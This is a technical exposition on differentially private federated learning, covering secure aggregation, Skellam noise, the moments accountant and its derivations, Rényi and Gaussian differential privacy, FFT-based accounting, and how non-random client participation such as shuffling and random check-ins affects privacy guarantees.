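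*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) explains that secure aggregation uses random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose one client holds the number 5, another holds 8, and they have secretly agreed on the random mask 37. Counting modulo 100, the first sends 5 + 37 = 42 and the second sends 8 − 37 = 71. The server learns nothing about either client's number from its masked value alone, but adding the two masked values gives 113, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of 5 and 8. Real protocols do this for every coordinate of the update and for many clients at once.

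Each client can scale its noise down by a factor of √n because variances add, so n shares with standard deviation zS/√n give the sum a standard deviation of zS. In the Reddit example, with S = 15, z = 1 and 1,250 clients, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.42 per coordinate instead of 15. If every client added the full 15, as local privacy would require, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.42 instead of 0.012.

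There is a technical obstacle: the masks need whole numbers, and Gaussian noise is continuous. Rounded Gaussian noise does not come with the usual guarantee, so researchers have looked for noise that is discrete from the start. Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, use the difference between two independent Poisson random counts, which follows the Skellam distribution. The sum of independent Skellam variables is again Skellam, so the total noise has a known distribution. The discrete version of the Gaussian lacks this property, which weakens its guarantee when many clients each add very little noise. In their method, each client goes through these steps:

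1. It clips its update and multiplies it by a large scaling factor.
2. It applies a random rotation that all clients share, which spreads the update evenly over the coordinates.
3. It rounds every coordinate to a whole number at random, so that 42.3 becomes 42 with probability 0.7 and 43 with probability 0.3. This keeps the average correct.
4. It repeats the rounding if the result is too long, because rounding can lengthen the update and so raise the sensitivity.
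5. It adds its share of Skellam noise and passes the result to secure aggregation.

The server undoes the rotation and the scaling. A larger scaling factor makes the rounding finer and brings the guarantee closer to that of Gaussian noise, but requires more bits per coordinate. With enough bits, Agarwal and colleagues matched the accuracy of Gaussian noise on three federated datasets.

Secure aggregation also restricts how the server can set S. The server can still use the method of Andrew and colleagues, which needs only the total of the bits, but not the median rule of Geyer and colleagues, which needs the length of every client's update. Clients also have to clip their own updates, and the server can't tell from the sum whether they did. A client that skips clipping gives up its own protection, but the noise still protects the others.

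Each client knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it from the published result. This hardly matters with 1,250 clients, but with ten hospitals it removes a tenth of the variance, so each hospital should add a ninth of the required variance instead of a tenth. The shares have to be larger still if several hospitals might pool what they know. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) instead has the noise added by three servers that jointly hold the sum in encrypted pieces. Each server adds half the required variance, so the full amount remains after any one of them subtracts its own share. The total variance is 50% more than a single trusted server would add.

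### Several local steps with example-level privacy

Hospitals often want to protect individual records, which makes the number of local steps matter again. Suppose each client clips every example's gradient to length C and adds noise at every step. One example can influence all the steps, so over ten steps it may move the client's update by up to 10C. A simple solution is to communicate after every step, but this is slow. Another is to rely only on each client's own noise, but this gives up the protection that the other clients' noise would add.

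Heikkilä proposes an analysis that avoids both. The final sum runs over all clients and all steps, and the order of summation doesn't matter. The analysis can therefore treat the server as if it received a separate total for each step, with the noise of all N clients in it, and then added up the totals. The server receives only the final sum, which is at least as private as the separate totals because it can be computed from them (post-processing). Each client's noise can then shrink in proportion to 1/√N for the same guarantee. The analysis assumes that all clients take the same number of steps at the same learning rate and that no example belongs to two clients.

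The proof's weak point is that it treats a client's state after each step as a fixed outside value, although that state contains the client's own earlier noise and no other client's. For instance, ten clients might take two steps each with noise σ, where one training example moves one client's first step by C. If that client's many other examples strongly magnify its state in the second step, and the other clients' data do not magnify theirs, its first step dominates the final sum. The ratio of signal to noise then approaches C/σ, but the analysis gives a bound of only √2 · C/(√10 · σ), or about 0.45 C/σ. Ordinary training may never come near this case, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it, so the result seems to need a further assumption about how local training magnifies or shrinks earlier noise.

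In Heikkilä's experiments, extra local steps raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on pictures of clothing and about 4 points on two other datasets, for the same computed ε and number of rounds. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) proves that, for a fixed total number of gradient updates, a single pass over the local data per round is best when local training is itself private. Under that constraint, more local passes mean fewer rounds, whereas in Heikkilä's experiments extra local steps mean more training. Hospitals that can easily run many rounds are closer to the theorem's setting, and those that can't are closer to Heikkilä's.

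## How the moments accountant adds up privacy loss

Adding up the ε of every round gives too loose a bound for a long training run. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the moments accountant, which gives a much smaller total ε for the same noise.

Abadi and colleagues designed the moments accountant for example-level privacy, in training that clips each example's gradient. McMahan and colleagues showed that it also works for whole clients in DP-FedAvg. The proof requires only that one client can change the sum of updates by at most S, that the server samples each client independently with probability q, and that the noise does not depend on the data.

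### The privacy loss and its log moment

Let D be a collection that includes a certain client's data and D′ the same collection without them. If training produces the outcome o, the privacy loss of that outcome is

c(o) = ln( P[A(D) = o] / P[A(D′) = o] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities for continuous outcomes. A loss of 0 means that the outcome is no evidence either way. A loss of 2 means that the outcome is e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the client as without. The outcome is random, so the loss is random too.

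For one round of Gaussian noise without client sampling, the loss has a simple form. Measure the sum of the updates in units of S, subtract what the other clients contributed, and look only at the direction of this client's update. The result x is normally distributed with standard deviation z. In the worst case its mean is 1 if the client took part and 0 if not, so

c(x) = (x² − (x − 1)²)/(2z²) = (2x − 1)/(2z²).

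With z = 1, the typical outcome x = 1 has a loss of 0.5, and the rarer outcome x = 3 has a loss of 2.5. When the client takes part, the loss c is normally distributed with mean 1/(2z²) and variance 1/z². The loss has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise can never satisfy the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

An (ε, δ) pair records very little of this distribution. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and that picking one point on the curve discards information about the rest. An accountant that combines one pair per round therefore starts from a poor description of each round. The moments accountant instead keeps the log moment

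α(λ) = max ln E[e^(λc(o))],

where o comes from A(D). The maximum covers every pair of adjacent collections, in either order, and everything that might have happened in earlier rounds. The positive number λ sets how much weight the rare outcomes with a large loss receive. Abadi and colleagues compute α(λ) for whole numbers up to 32 and pick the most useful one at the end.

### Why log moments add

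If two rounds have outcomes o₁ and o₂, the probability of seeing both is the probability of o₁ times the probability of o₂ given o₁. The ratio of the probabilities with and without the client is therefore a product of two ratios, and its logarithm is the sum c = c₁ + c₂.

If the two losses were independent, the log moments would add exactly. They are not independent, because the second round starts from the model that the first round produced. Mironov's proof deals with this by averaging over the second outcome first:

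E[e^(λ(c₁ + c₂))] = E[ e^(λc₁) · E[e^(λc₂) | o₁] ]
≤ E[e^(λc₁)] · e^(α₂(λ))
≤ e^(α₁(λ) + α₂(λ)).

The first inequality holds because α₂(λ) already covers the worst possible o₁. Repeating the step gives, for T rounds,

α(λ) ≤ α₁(λ) + α₂(λ) + … + α_T(λ).

The argument holds even when each round's model depends on earlier outcomes. Choosing the noise multiplier z, the sampling rate or the number of rounds in response to those outcomes needs extra care, so Abadi and colleagues fix all three before training. Adapting the clipping bound S privately is still allowed, because the noise changes in proportion to S and z stays the same.

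### From log moments back to ε and δ

The second property turns the total log moment into an ordinary guarantee. Markov's inequality says that a positive random quantity with mean m exceeds a value v with probability at most m/v. Applied to e^(λc), it gives

P[c ≥ ε] = P[e^(λc) ≥ e^(λε)] ≤ E[e^(λc)]/e^(λε) ≤ e^(α(λ) − λε).

Let B be the set of outcomes whose loss is at least ε. For any set O of outcomes,

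P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ P[A(D) ∈ O, outside B] + P[A(D) ∈ B]
≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + e^(α(λ) − λε).

This is the (ε, δ) inequality with δ = e^(α(λ) − λε). It holds for every λ, so the accountant may use whichever gives the smallest result:

δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε).

In practice δ is usually fixed and ε is the unknown. Solving for it gives

ε = min over λ of [ α(λ)/λ + ln(1/δ)/λ ].

This step loses something, because it counts every outcome in B as a complete failure of privacy, even one whose loss barely exceeds ε. *A Tail of Two Densities* (2019), an introduction to the mathematics of differential privacy, has an example with only two outcomes. The first has probability 3/5 with the client and 2/5 without, and the second has the reverse. For ε = ln(4/3), or about 0.29, the first outcome has too large a loss (ln 1.5, about 0.41), so a bound on the probability of B can't give a δ below 3/5. The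 definition itself needs only 3/5 − (4/3)(2/5) = 1/15. The exact formula gives each outcome partial weight:

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − c))].

### Gaussian noise without sampling

If c is normal with mean m and variance v, then ln E[e^(λc)] = λm + λ²v/2. Putting in the mean 1/(2z²) and variance 1/z² from above gives the log moment of one unsampled round:

α(λ) = λ(λ + 1)/(2z²).

Over T rounds it is T times as large, and the conversion becomes

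ε = T(λ + 1)/(2z²) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. They balance at λ = z√(2 ln(1/δ)/T), where

ε = T/(2z²) + √(2T ln(1/δ))/z.

For T = 100, z = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 0.5 and 4.8, so ε is about 5.3. The classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism, applied to each round separately with δ = 10⁻⁷, gives an ε of 0.57 per round, which adds up to 57 over the 100 rounds.

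While the second term dominates, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, because losses in different rounds partly cancel. A client whose presence shows a little in one round may look absent in the next.

### What client sampling adds

Most clients sit out most rounds, and an observer who doesn't know who was chosen learns less about each of them. This effect, amplification by sampling, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a round would be (ε, δ)-private for a client that always took part. Let P₁ be the probability of some set of outcomes when the client takes part and P₀ the probability when it doesn't. With sampling, the probability becomes

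(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 − q)P₀ + q(e^ε P₀ + δ)
= (1 + q(e^ε − 1))P₀ + qδ.

The sampled round therefore has ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ, and the same values hold for the reverse comparison. For small ε, ε′ is about qε. The calculation assumes that the server picks clients independently and at random, which deployed systems often can't do.

The moments accountant applies sampling to the whole distribution instead of to one (ε, δ) pair. Without the client, x follows μ₀ = N(0, z²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance z². With the client in the population, it follows the mixture

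μ = (1 − q)·N(0, z²) + q·N(1, z²).

A single number x is enough even though a model has millions of parameters, as *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) explains. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so one can rotate the coordinates until the client's update lies along the first axis. All the other coordinates then have the same distribution with or without the client. The random choice of the other clients can also be ignored, because mixing over many such choices can't make the privacy loss greater than it is for the worst single choice.

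Two expectations remain, one for each order of the two collections:

E₁ = average of (μ₀(x)/μ(x))^λ for x drawn from μ₀,
E₂ = average of (μ(x)/μ₀(x))^λ for x drawn from μ,

and α(λ) = ln max(E₁, E₂). Abadi and colleagues computed both by numerical integration. Mironov and colleagues later proved that E₂ is always at least as large as E₁, so the accountant can skip E₁. For a whole number λ they also replaced the integral with a finite sum:

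E₂ = Σₖ C(λ+1, k) · (1 − q)^(λ+1−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2z²)), for k from 0 to λ + 1,

where C(λ+1, k) is the binomial coefficient.

Sampling reduces the log moment by a factor of about q², not just q. To see why, let r be the ratio of the density of N(1, z²) to that of N(0, z²) at x. Then E₂ is the average of (1 + q(r − 1))^(λ+1) over x drawn from μ₀. Expand this in powers of q. The term in q contains the average of r − 1, which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. The first term that survives is

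q² · λ(λ + 1)/2 · (e^(1/z²) − 1).

For large z, a round's log moment with sampling is close to q²λ(λ + 1)/(2z²), which is q² times the log moment without sampling. With q = 0.01, each round adds about a ten-thousandth as much to the total log moment as it would without sampling.

The approximation fails if q or λ is too large. Abadi and colleagues prove that

α(λ) ≤ q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)z²) + O(q³λ³/z³)

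for z ≥ 1, q < 1/(16z) and whole numbers λ up to z² ln(1/(qz)). Mironov and colleagues remove the unspecified remainder. Their bound is 2q²λ(λ + 1)/z², for q up to 1/5, z of at least 4 and a limited range of λ. Some limit on λ is unavoidable, because the last term of the sum for E₂ is

exp( (λ + 1) · (λ/(2z²) − ln(1/q)) ).

The log moment of one round is negligible until λ approaches 2z² ln(1/q), then rises sharply. With q = 0.001 and z = 1, this threshold is 13.8, and the log moment rises from 0.0036 at λ = 13 to 1.6 at λ = 14.

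### How much smaller the total becomes

The best general method before the moments accountant was the strong composition theorem. It turns T rounds, each (ε, δ)-private, into a total of

√(2T ln(1/δ′)) · ε + Tε(e^ε − 1),

with a total failure probability of Tδ + δ′ for any positive δ′ one chooses. For small ε this also grows with the square root of T, but it starts from one (ε, δ) pair per round and makes no use of the shape of Gaussian noise. Abadi and colleagues compared the two methods for q = 0.01, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One epoch, or one expected pass over the data, is 100 rounds at this sampling rate.

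| Epochs | Rounds | ε by strong composition | ε by the moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

An attacker who is initially 50% sure that someone took part could become up to 99.99% sure under a bound of ε = 9.34, but at most 78% sure under a bound of 1.26 (ignoring δ). Both bounds describe the same training run, so the actual leakage is the same, and the smaller bound comes from a tighter proof.

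Applying the q² rule by replacing T with q²T in the formula for unsampled noise gives nearly the same figures, 1.23 and 2.52. The best λ is about 19 in the first case and 10 in the second, both well within the allowed range.

### A million clients and a million rounds

McMahan and colleagues used the moments accountant to calculate privacy loss for populations of different sizes, with all clients weighted equally. They set δ to K^(−1.1) for K clients, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a million clients.

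| Clients | Expected clients per round | z | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 10⁶ | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187.01 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.95 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The first row looks odd: one round costs 1.17, and the next 999 together cost only 0.11. The conversion formula explains this. It has one term that grows with the number of rounds, α(λ)/λ, and another, ln(1/δ)/λ, that doesn't. Here ln(1/δ) is 15.2, and the finite sum for E₂ gives the following split:

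| Rounds | Best λ | α(λ)/λ | ln(1/δ)/λ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.0003 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.01 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4.33 | 3.80 | 8.13 |

After one round, nearly all of ε comes from the δ term. A larger λ would shrink that term, but the log moment grows very rapidly once λ exceeds 13. As rounds accumulate, the log-moment term grows and the best λ falls. The smaller λ raises the δ term, which would otherwise stay the same.

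The value of 0.47 in the third row seems to result from capping λ at 32, the largest value that Abadi and colleagues considered necessary, since it equals 15.2/32. With z = 3, the moments start to grow sharply only near λ = 124, so trying larger values of λ would have given a smaller ε for one round.

The second row shows how a higher sampling rate increases privacy loss. Sampling ten times as many clients per round cuts the noise in the average tenfold at the same z, but makes q² a hundred times larger. The extra privacy loss is small after one round, but over a million rounds it adds up to enough to ruin the privacy guarantee.

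### The same method as Rényi differential privacy

Many papers and software libraries describe this accountant in terms of the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q, the divergence of order λ + 1 is

D_(λ+1)(P‖Q) = (1/λ) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^(λ+1)],

where E_Q means the average over outcomes drawn from Q. Averaging over P instead uses up one factor of P/Q, so E_P[(P/Q)^λ] = E_Q[(P/Q)^(λ+1)]. If P is the distribution of outcomes with the client and Q the one without, the left side is the average of e^(λc). Hence, after taking the maximum over adjacent collections,

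α(λ) = λ · D_(λ+1).

Mironov defined Rényi differential privacy as an upper limit ρ on this divergence, with a separate limit for each order. The limits add over rounds, just as log moments do. For unsampled Gaussian noise, ρ is (λ + 1)/(2z²). Mironov's conversion to an ordinary guarantee, ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/λ, is the moments accountant's formula in different notation. At infinite order, the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0, and at order 1 it limits the average privacy loss.

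Later work improved the conversion without touching the moments. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the same ρ also gives

ε = ρ + ln(λ/(λ + 1)) + (ln(1/δ) − ln(λ + 1))/λ.

For the example with 100 rounds and z = 10, this lowers ε from 5.3 to 4.73. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both conversions. Even a perfect conversion would give a looser bound than necessary if it used only orders above 1, because orders between 0 and 1 carry further information. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that leaving them out makes the result worse even for plain Gaussian noise.

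### Gaussian differential privacy

A different approach starts from the attacker's task. An attacker who has to decide whether a client took part can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, or a miss. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy by the whole trade-off between these two error rates. Training is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting any client is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) after a single draw. (This μ is a number, unlike the mixture μ above.)

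One unsampled round with noise multiplier z has μ = 1/z. Over several rounds the squares of the μ's add up, so T such rounds have μ = √T/z, and nothing is lost along the way. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the exact conversion, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1):

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

In the example with T = 100 and z = 10, μ is 1 and the exact ε is 4.38, so the original moments accountant's bound was about a fifth too high.

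For a single sampled round it can be far worse than that. Take the first entry of McMahan and colleagues' table, with q = 0.001 and z = 1. Without sampling, the exact formula gives ε = 3.55 at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Amplification by sampling turns this into

ε = ln(1 + 0.001 · (e^3.55 − 1)) ≈ 0.033

at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The table has 1.17, about 35 times as much. That entry is a valid upper bound, but it is almost entirely slack from the tail bound and says little about what one round reveals.

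There is no equally simple exact formula for many sampled rounds. However, the total privacy loss is a sum of many small contributions, so by a version of the central limit theorem it approaches the Gaussian case. Bu and colleagues derive the approximation

μ ≈ q · √(T(e^(1/z²) − 1)).

For Abadi and colleagues' run of 10,000 rounds, this gives μ = 0.25 and an ε of about 0.94 instead of 1.26. For a million rounds in McMahan and colleagues' first row, it gives an ε of about 7.0 instead of 8.13. In Bu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, ε fell from 1.19 to 0.83 in the most private setting, but only from 32.40 to 31.12 in the least private.

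They also report that, for one of these models, the central limit calculation guarantees that an attacker's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 77.6%, where pure guessing gives 100%. The moments accountant's ε of 3.01 guarantees a sum of only 9.4%. Most of this difference comes from expressing the guarantee as a single (ε, δ) pair. Even the central limit calculation's smaller ε of 2.32 guarantees only about 18% when read as a single pair.

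The central limit formula can underestimate ε, which makes training look more private than it is. For the single round with an exact ε of 0.033, it gives about 0.004. The formula is meant for long runs and is much more accurate there, but a privacy guarantee should be an upper bound. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes a refinement called the saddle-point accountant. It shifts weight towards large losses before applying the central limit theorem, and it gives precise bounds on the result.

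### Tracking the whole distribution

With enough computing power, an accountant can store the full distribution of the privacy loss, called the privacy loss distribution, instead of summarising it. Composing two mechanisms then means adding two random variables, as *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains.

In the two-outcome example above, the loss in one round is +0.405 with probability 0.6 and −0.405 with probability 0.4. After two independent rounds, the total is +0.811 with probability 0.36, 0 with probability 0.48, and −0.811 with probability 0.16. For ε = 0.5, only the largest total contributes to δ, and the exact formula gives δ = 0.36 · (1 − e^(0.5 − 0.811)) ≈ 0.096.

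Gaussian noise has a continuous range of losses, and a training run has thousands of rounds. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) handles both with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of computing the distribution of a sum:

1. Cut the range of possible losses off at −L and L and divide it into a fine grid.
2. Compute the loss distribution of one round on this grid.
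3. Take its Fourier transform, raise every entry to the power T, and transform back. The result approximates the distribution of the total loss.
4. Add up the contributions of all totals above ε, each weighted by 1 − e^(ε − c), to get δ.

Koskela and Honkela (2021), in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, extended the method to runs whose rounds differ, for example in their noise. They also bounded the slight numerical error that cutting and rounding introduce. A pessimistic grid never underestimates δ, so its result is a valid guarantee, while an optimistic grid gives a lower limit. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) computes both and uses the gap to measure how much of the reported ε comes from rounding.

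Google's open-source library dp_accounting includes an accountant of this kind, which is pessimistic by default. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) used version 0.4.3 of the library and lists the Rényi results alongside:

| ε from the privacy loss distribution | ε from Rényi accounting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 |
| 4.23 | 5.32 |
| 8 | 9.83 |

Each row describes the same training run with the same δ. The difference comes almost entirely from converting Rényi divergences into an (ε, δ) pair. A developer who has to meet a fixed ε can therefore add less noise by switching accountants. ε values from different papers are also hard to compare unless both papers name their accountant, and older values tend to be too high.

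### What every one of these totals assumes

All these methods produce a composition bound, which treats every intermediate model as public. They make this assumption in the first step, where they write the privacy loss of the whole run as the sum of the losses of its rounds. Someone who sees only the final model sees one set of parameters, and the privacy loss from releasing it is no longer that sum.

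Abadi and colleagues considered protecting only the final parameters. They rejected the idea because there is generally no useful, tight description of how those parameters depend on the training data, and adding enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

If the observer sees every round, no accountant can give a smaller valid ε than an exact (lossless) one. Yet *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) reports smaller ε values from a Rényi accountant than from lossless ones in most of the settings it compares, except for z = 1 or short runs, and the advantage generally grows with the number of iterations. Both results can be valid only if the Rényi accountant uses something beyond plain composition. One possible source of such gains is keeping the intermediate models secret, which provably lowers the bound for convex training.

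## When clients are not sampled at random

The accountant for sampled rounds assumes that each client joins each round with the same probability q, independently of the other clients and of whether it joined earlier rounds. It also assumes that nobody who sees the models knows which rounds a client joined.

The secrecy assumption matters a great deal. In the earlier example with 1,000 rounds, q = 0.001, z = 1 and δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, ε was 1.28. A client joins one round on average. If an observer knows which round that was, sampling no longer hides anything, and the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 5.2. A phone that joins ten rounds has an ε of about 20. (Both figures use zero-out adjacency, since the observer already knows when the client took part.)

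### Why phones break the assumption

At night, most phones meet the conditions for training, such as charging and being on wi-fi. Phones in the same time zone therefore tend to join the same rounds. A phone left on a charger all day can also join far more rounds than one that is rarely plugged in.

The server can't fix this by choosing phones at random. Balle, Kairouz and colleagues explain in *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (2020) that phones contact the server when they are ready, and the server by design can't contact a particular phone. It may not know how many phones there are. The server also sees which phones connect, so random participation gives no protection against the server unless the protocol hides which phones are taking part.

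Hospitals are easier to sample at random because the server has a list of them. But a consortium of ten hospitals usually wants most of them to take part in every round, and when the sampling probability q is close to 1, sampling adds little privacy.

### Fixed-size groups and shuffled batches

Even a server that can sample clients at random may do so in a way the moments accountant doesn't cover. Geyer and colleagues picked a fixed number of clients per round but used the moments accountant, whose proof requires independent draws. With a fixed group size, if a selected client is removed from the population, another takes its place. The sum can then change by 2S, as with replacement adjacency, but the accountant's bound only covers a change of S. At z = 1 and a small q, the log moment of a round can be about 31 times the accountant's value, since (e⁴ − 1)/(e − 1) ≈ 31.

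Shuffling causes a similar problem in non-federated training. The trainer shuffles the examples, splits them into equal-sized batches and trains on each batch in turn, so each example appears exactly once per pass. Many developers train this way but report the ε for independent sampling.

Suppose each batch holds 100 examples and every example except the target contributes −1. A batch without the target sums to −100 before noise, so the other batches help an observer work out where the target is. If examples are sampled independently, knowing which other examples are in a batch doesn't help determine whether the target is in it.

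Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the resulting gap. They took 101 combinations of noise, batch count and training length from two earlier papers on private image and language models. For each, they simulated a simplified version of training in which the attacker controls every gradient, and used the attacker's error rates to get a lower bound on the true ε. The lower bound clearly exceeded the ε for independent sampling in two-thirds of the settings. In the worst case, a language-model setting, the ε for independent sampling was 3.00 and the lower bound was 12.73. Ignoring δ, an attacker's odds can rise by a factor of up to 20 at the first value and about 340,000 at the second.

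The gap between the measured and reported ε depends heavily on what the attacker can insert. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the reported one in every setting tested. When the attacker could also insert one gradient into each batch, the measured ε for a small image classifier was 3.46 instead of the reported 1.0 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Ordinary shuffled training may therefore leak much less than an ε of 12.73 would allow, but the reported figure is still not a valid guarantee. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion by proving lower bounds for shuffling over several passes.

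Incomplete shuffling weakens privacy further. Some software shuffles only within a buffer, so an example near the start of the file always lands in an early batch. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.12 with a buffer of 1,000 out of 10,000 records and 0.31 with full shuffling. The figure for independent sampling was 0.2. Phones that can train only at night, local time, have a similar problem, because anyone who knows a phone's time zone can rule out most rounds.

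### Random check-ins

Balle and colleagues proposed letting the clients supply the randomness. Their basic protocol has m time steps:

1. Each client decides with probability p to take part at all. If it does, it picks one of the m steps at random.
2. At each step, the server picks one client at random from those that have checked in and sends it the current model.
3. That client adds noise to its gradient and returns it.
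4. If nobody has checked in, the server updates the model with pure noise, so that an observer can't tell that the step was empty.

The noise in step 3 must give each contribution a guarantee of ε₀ by itself, with no δ. This keeps the client's choice of step hidden: each noisy output reveals so little that an observer's estimate of when the client took part stays close to 1/m for every step. For replacing one client's data, the whole run then has

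ε = p(e^ε₀ − 1) · √(2e^ε₀ · ln(1/δ)/m) + p² · e^ε₀ (e^ε₀ − 1)²/(2m).

With 100,000 phones, 10,000 steps, p = 0.1, ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.015. However, about 37% of the steps are empty and add only noise. Raising p to 0.3 cuts the share of empty steps to 5% but triples ε.

The server doesn't need to know the number of phones, but it must be trustworthy, and outsiders must not be able to see who communicates with it. The requirement on the local noise is a bigger drawback. An ε₀ of 1 for a single contribution requires a lot of noise, and Gaussian noise doesn't qualify, because its guarantee always includes a δ. Balle and colleagues have a version of the theorem for such noise, with e^(8ε₀) in place of e^ε₀. In the same example it gives an ε of about 14,000, which is useless, since a client that contributes at most once already has an ε of 1 without amplification.

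*Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) presents a numerical method that does handle Gaussian noise. Clients again decide for themselves whether to join, but the protocol needs a trusted shuffler, a party that passes on their messages in random order.

Another version by Balle and colleagues allows for clients that are available only part of the time. Each client is online for a window of m steps and picks one of them. The formula stays the same with p = 1, but m is now the length of the window instead of the whole run. For ε₀ = 1, a window of 10,000 steps gives an ε of 0.15 and one of 1,000 steps gives 0.47. The proof assumes that clients come online in order, one per step, but real phones come online less regularly.

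### Clients that flip a coin in every round

A client can also decide afresh in each round, joining with probability q. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, analyse this scheme for example-level privacy. Each client that joins also samples its own examples, with probability r each, and the server adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. One round then has

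ε = ln(1 + qr(e^ε′ − 1)),

where ε′ is a free parameter that also determines δ. An example enters a round with probability qr, but examples from the same client come in together. If a client contributes many of them, the sum moves noticeably and an observer can guess that the client took part. The guarantee then gets close to the one for known participation.

Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz calculated how much noise a round needs for ε = 0.015 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The table gives the noise's standard deviation as a multiple of the clipping bound for one example.

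| Clients | Secret participation | Known participation | All clients join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,264 with 30 examples each | 1.065 | 7.65 | 22.4 |
| 697 with 1,000 examples each | 0.646 | 0.873 | 1.103 |

In the first case, q = 0.001 and r = 0.1, so most of the protection comes from hiding which clients took part, and without that secrecy the noise must be seven times as large. In the second, q = 0.1 and r = 0.001, so most of the protection comes from the sampling inside each client.

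For client-level privacy, the moments accountant requires that each client join a round based on an independent coin flip. A phone that is offline during a round can't join it and so loses no privacy in it. However, the server has to accept every phone that volunteers, so the size of a round varies with the number of phones online.

If the server isn't trustworthy, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz suggest that clients sitting out a round send pure noise, so that the server can't tell them from participants. Every available client then has to communicate in every round, so sampling no longer reduces communication. Each client also has to add its own noise, which lowers accuracy.

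### Joining a fixed number of rounds

When independent coin flips decide who joins each round, some clients join more rounds than others. With q = 0.001 and 1,000 rounds, about one client in 270 joins five or more. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (Dong, Chen and Ozgur, 2025) avoids this with Balanced Iteration Subsampling, in which each client independently picks exactly k of the T rounds at random and keeps its choice secret. Random check-ins with p = 1 are the case k = 1, if every client that checks in gets to contribute.

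Their bound covers the whole run at once. For Gaussian noise with multiplier z, the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1 is at most

ρ = ln Σₗ Pₗ · e^((λ+1)l/(2z²)), for l from 0 to k,

where Pₗ = C(k, l) · C(T − k, k − l)/C(T, k) is the probability that two independently drawn schedules have exactly l rounds in common. The less two random schedules overlap, the harder it is to tell when a client took part. The usual conversion from ρ to ε then gives the total.

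For one round out of 1,000, with z = 1 and δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the best λ is 11 and ε is 1.72. This is higher than the 1.28 for independent sampling only because the formula is less accurate in order to be faster to compute. Dong and colleagues give a tighter bound that is slower to compute, and in their comparisons its guarantees were always at least slightly better than those for independent sampling.

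When a client joins a fixed number of rounds, joining one makes it less likely to join others. Che and Xu (2026) prove in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that, when participation is negatively associated in this way, the Rényi divergence between training with and without the client is at most its value under independent sampling at the same average rate, for any whole-number order from 2 up. The 1.28 is therefore valid for a client that joins exactly one of the 1,000 rounds.

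The result also covers random check-ins where the server adds Gaussian noise and there is no local guarantee. It is about single examples, but the argument requires only a limit on the size of each contribution, so the result should also apply to clipped client updates.

The opposite kind of dependence is harmful. Che and Xu consider a participant that joins either all of four rounds or none, with probability 1/2 each and z = 1. The second moment of the likelihood ratio is then 14.40, compared with 4.18 for independent sampling. Phones that are nearly always or almost never available are closer to this case than to a fixed count.

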